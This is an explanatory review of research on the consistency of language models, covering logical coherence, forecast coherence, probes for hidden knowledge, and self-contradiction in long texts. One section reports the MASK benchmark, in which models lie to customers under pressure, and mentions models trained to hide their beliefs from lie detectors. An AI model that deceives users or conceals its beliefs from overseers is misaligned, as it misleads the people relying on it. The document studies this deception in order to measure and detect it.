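Larger models often did worse on this test. In the Gemma 3 family, the pass rate fell from 80% for the smallest model to 45% for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and the formula shows why. A model with p = 0.1 and q = 0.1 accepts neither sentence but scores 0.91 and passes, while one with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 scores 0.37 and fails. The second model may have learned that a Golden Retriever is a mammal and still have a low q, because people usually write "dog" in that position and the rescaling may not fully correct for this.

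Symmetry has received less attention. In a small experiment on mathematical sentences, *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that about one in ten judgements that one sentence contradicts another did not hold when the two were swapped.

### Points on a line, points in a plane and family trees

Lin and colleagues tested whether many answers fit together at once. They treated dates as points on a line and asked which of two artworks came out first, or which of two people was born first. For points in a plane, they asked where one American city or state, or one place on an invented map, lies relative to another. They also gave each model ten family relationships among 11 people and asked it to work out the rest. They ran the tests on 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

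To score answers about dates, Lin and colleagues drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for each answer. If the answers are consistent, the items can be ordered so that every arrow points forward. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one arrow points backward in any order. Finding the order with the fewest backward arrows is too slow for large sets, so they used a quick approximation and counted the backward arrows that remained. For places, they scored east–west and north–south separately.

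Twenty items form 190 pairs. The researchers asked about each pair in both directions, which gave 380 answers, but they calculated the percentages by dividing the number of backward arrows by 190. DeepSeek-R1's score of 3.7% on artworks therefore corresponds to 7 answers out of 380, or less than 2%. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, because its two answers about each pair would conflict.

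The last two columns below are plain error rates, because the prompt contained enough information to settle every answer.

| % (lower is better) | Artworks | Early historical figures | US states, east–west | Invented map, east–west | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 26.7 | 9.8 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 0.9 | 72.7 | 13.7 |
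| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 70.4 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 88.2 | 76.2 | 68.6 |

The scores for US states are high because longitudes there are negative, and many models sometimes, but not always, made mistakes when comparing numbers such as −82 and −91. A model that always made this mistake would produce a perfectly consistent map with east and west swapped.

The invented map tests composition. In the version shown in the table, the prompt gave each place's position relative to the previous one, so a model had to add up the steps. GPT-4o got 73% of the east–west answers wrong in this version, but made no errors when the prompt gave coordinates instead. On the family tree, most errors involved in-laws or a person's gender. For example, DeepSeek-R1 described one person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

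The researchers also gave models a self-contradictory chain of positions and allowed them to point out the contradiction. o4-mini did so 99% of the time and GPT-4o 15%.

### Repairing an order

Lin and colleagues tried two ways to remove the contradictions from a finished set of answers. The graph-based repair reverses the backward arrows, which leaves a single order. The energy-based repair starts from an order and adjusts it to fit the answers. It gives each item i a position x_i on a line, and each answer that i comes before j adds a penalty of

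max(0, 1 + x_i − x_j)

The penalty is zero once j is at least one unit beyond i. The software then moves the items in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

Both repairs always produce consistent answers, but their accuracy depends on the original answers. The repaired map based on GPT-4o's answers resembled the real United States, with some states slightly out of place. The map from Qwen2-7B, a small model, was close to random. When the researchers reversed a few true answers at random, the energy-based repair recovered the true order almost completely, but it made more errors as they reversed more answers.

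A little outside information helps a lot when a model is already mostly right. Supplying 14 true comparisons and deducing three more by transitivity corrected GPT-4o's whole east–west order of the states, which involves 1,275 comparisons.

### Choosing which answers to give up

The same approach works for statements that have no natural order. BeliefBank (Kassner and colleagues, 2021) adds a memory to a language model so that its answers can be compared. ConCoRD (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) uses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In this kind of repair, each answer is a node in a network, weighted by the model's confidence, and each contradiction is a weighted link. The software looks for the set of truth values that violates the least total weight.

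Suppose a model has judged three statements to be true:

- A: "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" (weight 5)
- B: "The Danube reaches the sea in Romania" (weight 4)
- C: "The Danube flows into the Adriatic" (weight 7)

A and C contradict each other. So do B and C, because Romania has no Adriatic coast. Give each contradiction a weight of 10. Three statements can be true or false in eight combinations:

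| Still true | Weight of reversed answers | Weight of remaining contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **A and B** | **7** | **0** | **7** |
| A and C | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| B and C | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A only | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| B only | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C only | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| None | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Keeping A and B and rejecting C gives the lowest total penalty. The model was more confident in C than in either A or B, but A and B together outweigh it. The method's main attraction is that it can use several related answers to correct a confident mistake.

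The repair can also remove correct answers. If A had a weight of 2 instead of 5, rejecting both A and B would remove a total weight of 6, less than the 7 removed by rejecting C. The repaired answers would then be consistent but would include the false claim that the Danube flows into the Adriatic. The number of combinations also doubles with each added statement, so larger cases need a specialised solver. Unlike training a model on the implications of a fact, the repair leaves the model unchanged.

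### The reversal curse

In an early and much-discussed failure, models could recall facts in only one direction. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model then given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than any random word. Berglund and colleagues also trained models on text that put the description first for other invented people, to test the opposite direction.

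*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) also tests GPT-4 on facts about real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name the child of each of these parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy may have led it to refuse some of these questions, but the researchers found the same gap in Llama 1 models that had no such training.

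Pres and colleagues count this as a consistency failure, although it is milder than a contradiction because failing to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son doesn't conflict with the model's earlier answer.

The reversal curse comes from how models learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training on "A is B" reinforces predicting B from text containing A, but does not directly reinforce predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, forward and reverse facts occupy different blocks of a weight matrix, and training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block at zero.

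Training on more text may not solve the problem, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models on each text twice, once forward and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) instead changed the training objective, which improved performance on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points.

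These remedies may not give a model a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods and found that reversal worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the missing name. Evidence from inside the networks suggested that they stored the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries.

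### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

Probabilities have to fit together too. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain in Vienna tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. A bettor who treats these probabilities as fair prices would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost 1.10 together, but exactly one pays out, so the bettor loses 0.10 whatever the weather. If the two probabilities summed to 0.9, the bettor would instead lose 0.10 by selling both tickets.

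A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula for the payoff:

Π = Σ s_j(1_j − q_j)

where q_j is the probability the model gives to event j, s_j is the stake, and 1_j is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. With both stakes at 1, the model's payoff is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 if it rains and −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.10 if it stays dry. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti states that such bets exist exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all.

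In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on four kinds of forecast: negation, paraphrases, quantities that can move in only one direction (such as the 100-metre world record), and Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of the negation tests and 59% of the Bayes' rule tests. Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

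Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten checks and scored each by the profit a trader could guarantee. Errors near 0 and 1 count for more in this score. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation score about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.06, although both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.10. The researchers set the failure threshold at 0.01. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks.

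Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day, each in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked. In the Vienna example, the trader stakes two units to win 0.10, so the profit per unit is 0.05. This number is also the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. In the example, moving each probability by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

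All 15 models were incoherent on average, but to very different degrees. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had an average incoherence of 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point, which is of little practical importance. Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199, so at least one probability in a typical set had to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so randomness was not the main cause of its incoherence. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, which suggests that the model can give coherent probabilities when related events appear together. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the incoherence worse.

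### When nobody knows the right answer

Consistency checks need no answer key, so Fluri and colleagues could also use them on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board should not change who is winning. But in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, an error that a beginner could recognise. Andrews and Sarkar similarly checked forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found incoherent ones even though nobody could yet mark them for accuracy.

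Passing such checks proves little by itself. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Models with more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Paleka and colleagues also found a positive correlation overall, but it varied by consistency check. It was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.60 for negation on questions from forecasting websites. On questions drawn from news articles, the correlation for negation was −0.36, so models that did better on that check tended to be less accurate. Stronger models may simply be better at both, in which case making a model more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate.

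Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove guaranteed losses on one or two checks at a time. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably more consistent on the others or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues found a similar problem with prompting. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question first reduced strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

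A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the check on conditional probabilities. That check requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. The product is 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%.

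## Do a model's answers match what it knows?

A wrong answer does not prove that a model never learned a fact. GPT-4, for example, could name Tom Cruise's mother but often could not name a famous person when given their parent's name. A model's answers can also agree with each other and still conflict with its internal knowledge, which is information that researchers can recover from its weights or its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). Researchers disagree about how to define such knowledge. *Beyond Questions* (2026) calls the definition unsettled and judges knowledge only by a model's outputs.

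### Three measures of knowledge

One way to find unexpressed knowledge is to check whether the right answer ever appears, across several wordings of a question (accuracy on any wording) or across many samples. But this also counts lucky guesses. A model that picked at random among four seas would name the right one at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time.

Another way is to check whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collect many candidate answers to a question, give each a score, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge is

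K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can be the probability that the model produces the answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

The third measure uses the same formula but takes the scores from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the model's outputs.

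They give the example of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, answering "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Correct answers are in bold.

| Candidate answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volvo Buses** | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Volvo** | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
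| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks the two correct answers highest. This result is perfect only as a ranking, because the probe scores every candidate below 0.5 and would reject all six if used to classify them one at a time.

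### A probe experiment, step by step

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. The experiment ran as follows:

1. They took about 2,000 training questions and kept mostly those that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. That answer served as the correct example, and they sampled at a high temperature until they also had a wrong one.
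2. They fed each question and answer back into the model and recorded the activations, a long list of numbers h.
3. They trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself did not change.
4. For each of about 1,700 new questions, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the greedy answer. Another language model marked them all. If the reference answer was missing, as it was for 64% of questions, the researchers added it.
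5. They calculated K from the probe's scores and from three scores based on the model's outputs.

The probe had a higher K than the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms, so a K of 0.50 would become 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

On 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate. The probe was probably not just ranking answers by their likelihood, since the model was extremely unlikely to generate the correct ones.

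Hidden knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for majority voting. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that would require knowing the answer in advance.

### What does a probe detect?

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting something other than truth, such as how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this by comparing two probes that predict whether a model's answers are correct, one using that model's own activations and the other using a different model's. If the second probe does just as well, the first probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model has any special information about its own answers.

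Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no clear advantage of this kind. They gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed, but no consistent advantage in mathematics. Some of what probes read therefore seems to be specific to the model, but a probe can have a high overall score even when that part is small.

False answers can also look like remembered facts inside a model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that errors based on strong associations can follow nearly the same route through the network as correct answers. Activations mainly showed whether a model was recalling something, regardless of whether it was true.

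Gekhman and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing answers to the same question, so a probe can't score higher by detecting that the question is easy. But they tested only one wording of each question, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters.

### Stored but not recalled

Some of the same researchers later studied much larger models, whose activations are not public. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), they used only the models' behaviour to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall.

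The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the point where the answer appeared, then asked it to continue the text in one prompt and to answer a question in another. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and counted the fact as stored if more than half were right on either prompt. They counted the model as knowing the fact if it passed the same threshold on each of four other questions, asked without the text. Two of these asked for the fact in the order Wikipedia gives it, and two in reverse.

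GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11–12%.

Gemini 3 Pro had more difficulty recalling rare facts than common ones. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed pages.

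None of the questions needed several steps of inference, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. Calderon and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored, rather than work out answers from other facts or guess better. Models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

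They also suggest a different explanation for hidden knowledge. A fact that seems accessible only through a probe might come out with the right prompt. This could help explain the 1,000 failed samples in the earlier experiment, which all answered the same wording, but nobody has shown that it does.

In the later study, the wording itself made no significant difference to the overall distribution of scores. Scores on individual facts could still have changed, because such changes can cancel out, as they do in average accuracy.

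Calderon and colleagues also found that models that did poorly on reversed questions could pick the right answer from a list, and they take this as evidence that the models learned the facts in both directions. A simpler explanation is that the models used only the forward version of each fact. For example, if the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, a model can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the question.

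### Searching for knowledge through consistency

Most probes learn from examples that someone has labelled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and so could be useful for questions that people cannot answer. It looks for a pattern in the model's activations that has the logical properties of truth.

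The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Does the Danube flow into the Black Sea? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". It records the activations for each text and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible:

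L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. It would also be zero if both texts got 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five older models, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage further errors. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Contrast-consistent search scored 83.8% on UnifiedQA with the misleading prompt, slightly above its result with the normal prompt.

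However, the loss can't be used to tell which side is "true", because a probe that got every answer backwards could have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy using whichever of the two labellings gave the better result.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can bring the loss to zero. For example, the loss is zero if p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the river's name begins with a letter from A to M, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 whenever it doesn't.

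| Question | A to M? | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Danube flow into the Black Sea? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Elbe flow into the Baltic? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Does the Volga flow into the Caspian? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Does the Rhône flow into the Atlantic? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it is right only half the time. Knowledge should be consistent between a statement and its negation, though many other things are consistent in this way too.

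The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it would. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, or chance, and in many training runs it had learned to tell the two added words apart perfectly. They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probe mostly predicted Alice's opinion.

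They also cite Emmons (2023), who found that a standard statistical method was 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. This method finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and it does not use the consistency loss. The success of contrast-consistent search may therefore come more from the paired texts than from the consistency requirement.

### When a model says something else

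A model may produce the same false sentence whether it fails to recall a fact or recalls it but states the opposite. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to compare the sentence with what the model answers when it has no reason to mislead anyone. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* around this comparison.

Suppose a travel company tells its chatbot to sell a Danube cruise to customers who want to see the Adriatic. MASK would give a model a prompt of this kind, written to create pressure to lie. In separate sessions it would ask neutrally, three times, whether the Danube flows into the Adriatic, and add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The benchmark then compares the belief with the statement made under pressure, as in this invented example:

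| Neutral answers | Statement to the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | Black Sea | Honest and accurate |
| Black Sea | Adriatic | Lie |
| Adriatic | Adriatic | Honest but inaccurate |
| Adriatic | Black Sea | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Conflicting | Either | No belief, so not a lie |

The full benchmark has 1,500 such situations. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

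Later models' honesty scores vary widely. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, scores Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning at 95% and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 at 45%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 88.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and around 45% for Code World Model.

The leaderboard's honesty score is 100% minus the rate of lying, so evasive replies and conflicting neutral answers, which together make up about 25–35% of responses, count as honest. A model could therefore improve its score by becoming less consistent, a risk that the forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* also raises.

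In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers tried to make Llama 3.3 70B more honest by changing its activations while it answered. Its score rose from 53.6% to 81.2%. The change taught the model no new facts, which suggests that many of its false statements did not come from a lack of knowledge.

MASK can also miss lies because it checks only one proposition per response. If it checks what a chatbot says about the Danube, it can miss a lie about the price. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that a language model that read whole transcripts often found lies in responses MASK had labelled honest. This is a bigger problem for deciding whether a particular response is a lie than for comparing models.

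A probe that could read a model's beliefs might catch such lies directly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested 13 models trained to hide their beliefs, after confirming the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning. The detectors that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. One that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but this was partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up there.

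### Do unstable answers count as beliefs?

MASK treats a model whose neutral answers conflict as having no belief. Whether that is right depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs.

On the interpretationist view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Contradictory answers therefore count against the claim that a model has beliefs, because they make it harder to find any set of beliefs that fits its answers. One reply is that people also answer a question differently when it is framed differently, and give probabilities that break the rules of probability theory, yet few would conclude that people believe nothing.

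Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist view. They asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment turned out. They used 16 prompts for each case. In three, they asked in different ways how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision that depended on it.

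Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about that case. For each decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and β is positive. A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, but chance still plays a part. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

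For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them. On this account, a model that gives unstable answers may still have a belief. If it answers "yes" in six runs out of ten, it may have a moderate degree of belief, which each answer expresses imperfectly.

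A sceptic can accept the predictions and still deny that they show belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A simple formula that calculated a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and determined every decision from that risk, would pass the same test. An interpretationist can accept that the formula has a very limited form of belief. Anyone who finds that absurd will also want evidence about what happens inside the system.

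In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model to produce its outputs. The "Banana" probe shows why coherence alone is not enough. Hidden knowledge may not meet the last condition, since a probe may read information that the model does not use in its answer.

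Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates after each passage. About half the variation in the estimates came from differences between the passages. Two runs can therefore reach different conclusions, and each can remain consistent with its own. Since both runs use the same weights, it makes more sense to attribute those beliefs to the individual runs than to the model as a whole.

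### What models say about themselves

A model's behavior can also be inconsistent with its description of itself. For instance, if its stated confidence in rain is 60%, it should accept a bet that wins two points if it rains and loses one if it doesn't, because the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is one third here.

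Smolin and Wilder included such bets among their decisions and also posed the same choices in two other forms, either stating the threshold outright or saying how bad each kind of mistake would be. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds in all three forms. Weaker models often had different thresholds for different forms, and many needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined.

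Stated confidence was less reliable in older models. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), Mahaut, Aina and colleagues compared five ways to estimate how sure eight open-weight models were of a fact, and found that trained probes were the most reliable. A model's confidence often changed when the researchers paraphrased or translated the input, so a single estimate could be misleading even when the method was sound.

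Models can sometimes report on what they have just done. After GPT-4o gave its MASK responses, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies.

A different task is for a model to predict its own behaviour. A tester might ask whether it would refuse a certain request, then send the request in a new session and compare. Pres et al. count such predictions as self-descriptions, which should agree with the model's behaviour across many inputs. Accurate predictions don't necessarily come from self-knowledge, since an outsider who had seen enough of the model's replies could also make them. Binder et al. (2024), cited by Pres et al., therefore compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The first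 model's predictions were more accurate on simple tasks.

When a model's description of its own behavior is wrong, developers can restore consistency by changing either the behavior or the description. Suppose a model answers that it would refuse to write a phishing email and then writes one. Developers could train it to refuse, or they could train it to answer that it would comply. Both make the model consistent with itself, but only training it to refuse prevents the email.

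## Why do long texts and conversations contradict themselves?

Each sentence of a coherent text has to fit the ones before it. Here is an invented passage in which one sentence doesn't:

> The bridge at Lindwerth opened in 1874 and was the town's first crossing of the Danube. The stone for its five piers came by barge from a quarry upstream. Farmers on the south bank, who had depended on a ferry, could now walk to the market in ten minutes. The town celebrated the bridge's hundredth birthday with fireworks in 1984.

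A bridge that opened in 1874 turned 100 in 1974. Every sentence is plausible by itself, and a reader can notice the mistake only by comparing the first with the last. Even then, the reader can't tell whether the bridge opened in 1884, the fireworks took place in 1974 or the town celebrated ten years late. Anyone who needs either date has to look it up elsewhere, and has some reason to doubt the details about the ferry and the quarry too.

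### How a contradiction gets into a text

A model writes such a passage one token at a time. The probability it gives to a whole text of n tokens is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The opening date affects the rest of the passage only through these conditional probabilities. It makes "1974" more likely as the last word but does not rule out "1984". If the model gives "1984" a probability of 0.05, sampling will produce the wrong year in one passage out of 20. No later step compares the two dates unless the model, or another program, goes back over the text.

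Once the model has written "1984", the date becomes context for what it writes next. The model may explain the mistake by adding that flood damage had delayed the celebration by ten years, which removes the contradiction but adds another invented fact. Or it may mention "the fireworks of 1974" two paragraphs later without acknowledging the mistake. A model that reasons before it answers may catch the error in a draft, but it can't change a token in the finished reply.

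Length makes contradictions more likely even if the model writes as well at the end as at the start. Suppose each new sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contradicting an earlier one. A text of 500 sentences then has a 39% chance of containing at least one contradiction (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

The model may also use a relevant detail, such as a date, less reliably when thousands of other tokens surround it. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which a simulated user requests changes to a website over many turns, the context can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well in the early turns and much worse later. Limiting how much text Claude 4 Sonnet received improved its results, but they stayed far below its single-turn results.

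### Writing the same sentence twice

An early study found contradictions by making a model write each sentence of a text again. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, asked four models for short encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 people, things and other subjects. In one example, ChatGPT described the computer scientist William T. Freeman, and the procedure ran as follows:

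1. ChatGPT wrote that Freeman "was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States".
2. A small program reduced this sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, then deleted the object, which left "He; was born; ___". ChatGPT received the text up to that point and wrote a new sentence to fill the gap: "He was born in 1960."
3. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain whether the two sentences contradicted each other and then to answer yes or no. It answered yes.
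4. They asked it to remove the conflicting information and keep the rest, which left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

They went through each description three times and deleted any sentence that still produced a contradiction. Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. Both versions were also wrong in 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so deleting the disputed detail is safer than choosing between them.

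This procedure drew out contradictions for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's, a small open-weight model. It removed 89.5% of ChatGPT's contradictions and left about as many informative sentences as before. About a third of the contradictions concerned details that the researchers could not check on Wikipedia or through a web search, so looking facts up would not have caught them. But finding the contradictions cost 79 times as much as writing the description, and removing them 90 times as much.

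These percentages measure something close to run-to-run consistency at a fixed point in a text. They don't show how often a reader would find a contradiction. Freeman's second birth date, for example, was never part of the description, because ChatGPT wrote it only when the researchers asked for the sentence again. Mündler and colleagues left contradictions between different parts of the same text to later work.

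### Contradictions in long stories

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. In one hospital scene, for example, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his file but Robert Wilson on his identity card.

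The table shows some of the results. Many models wrote much less than requested, so the last column adjusts for length. It averages the rates of individual stories, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

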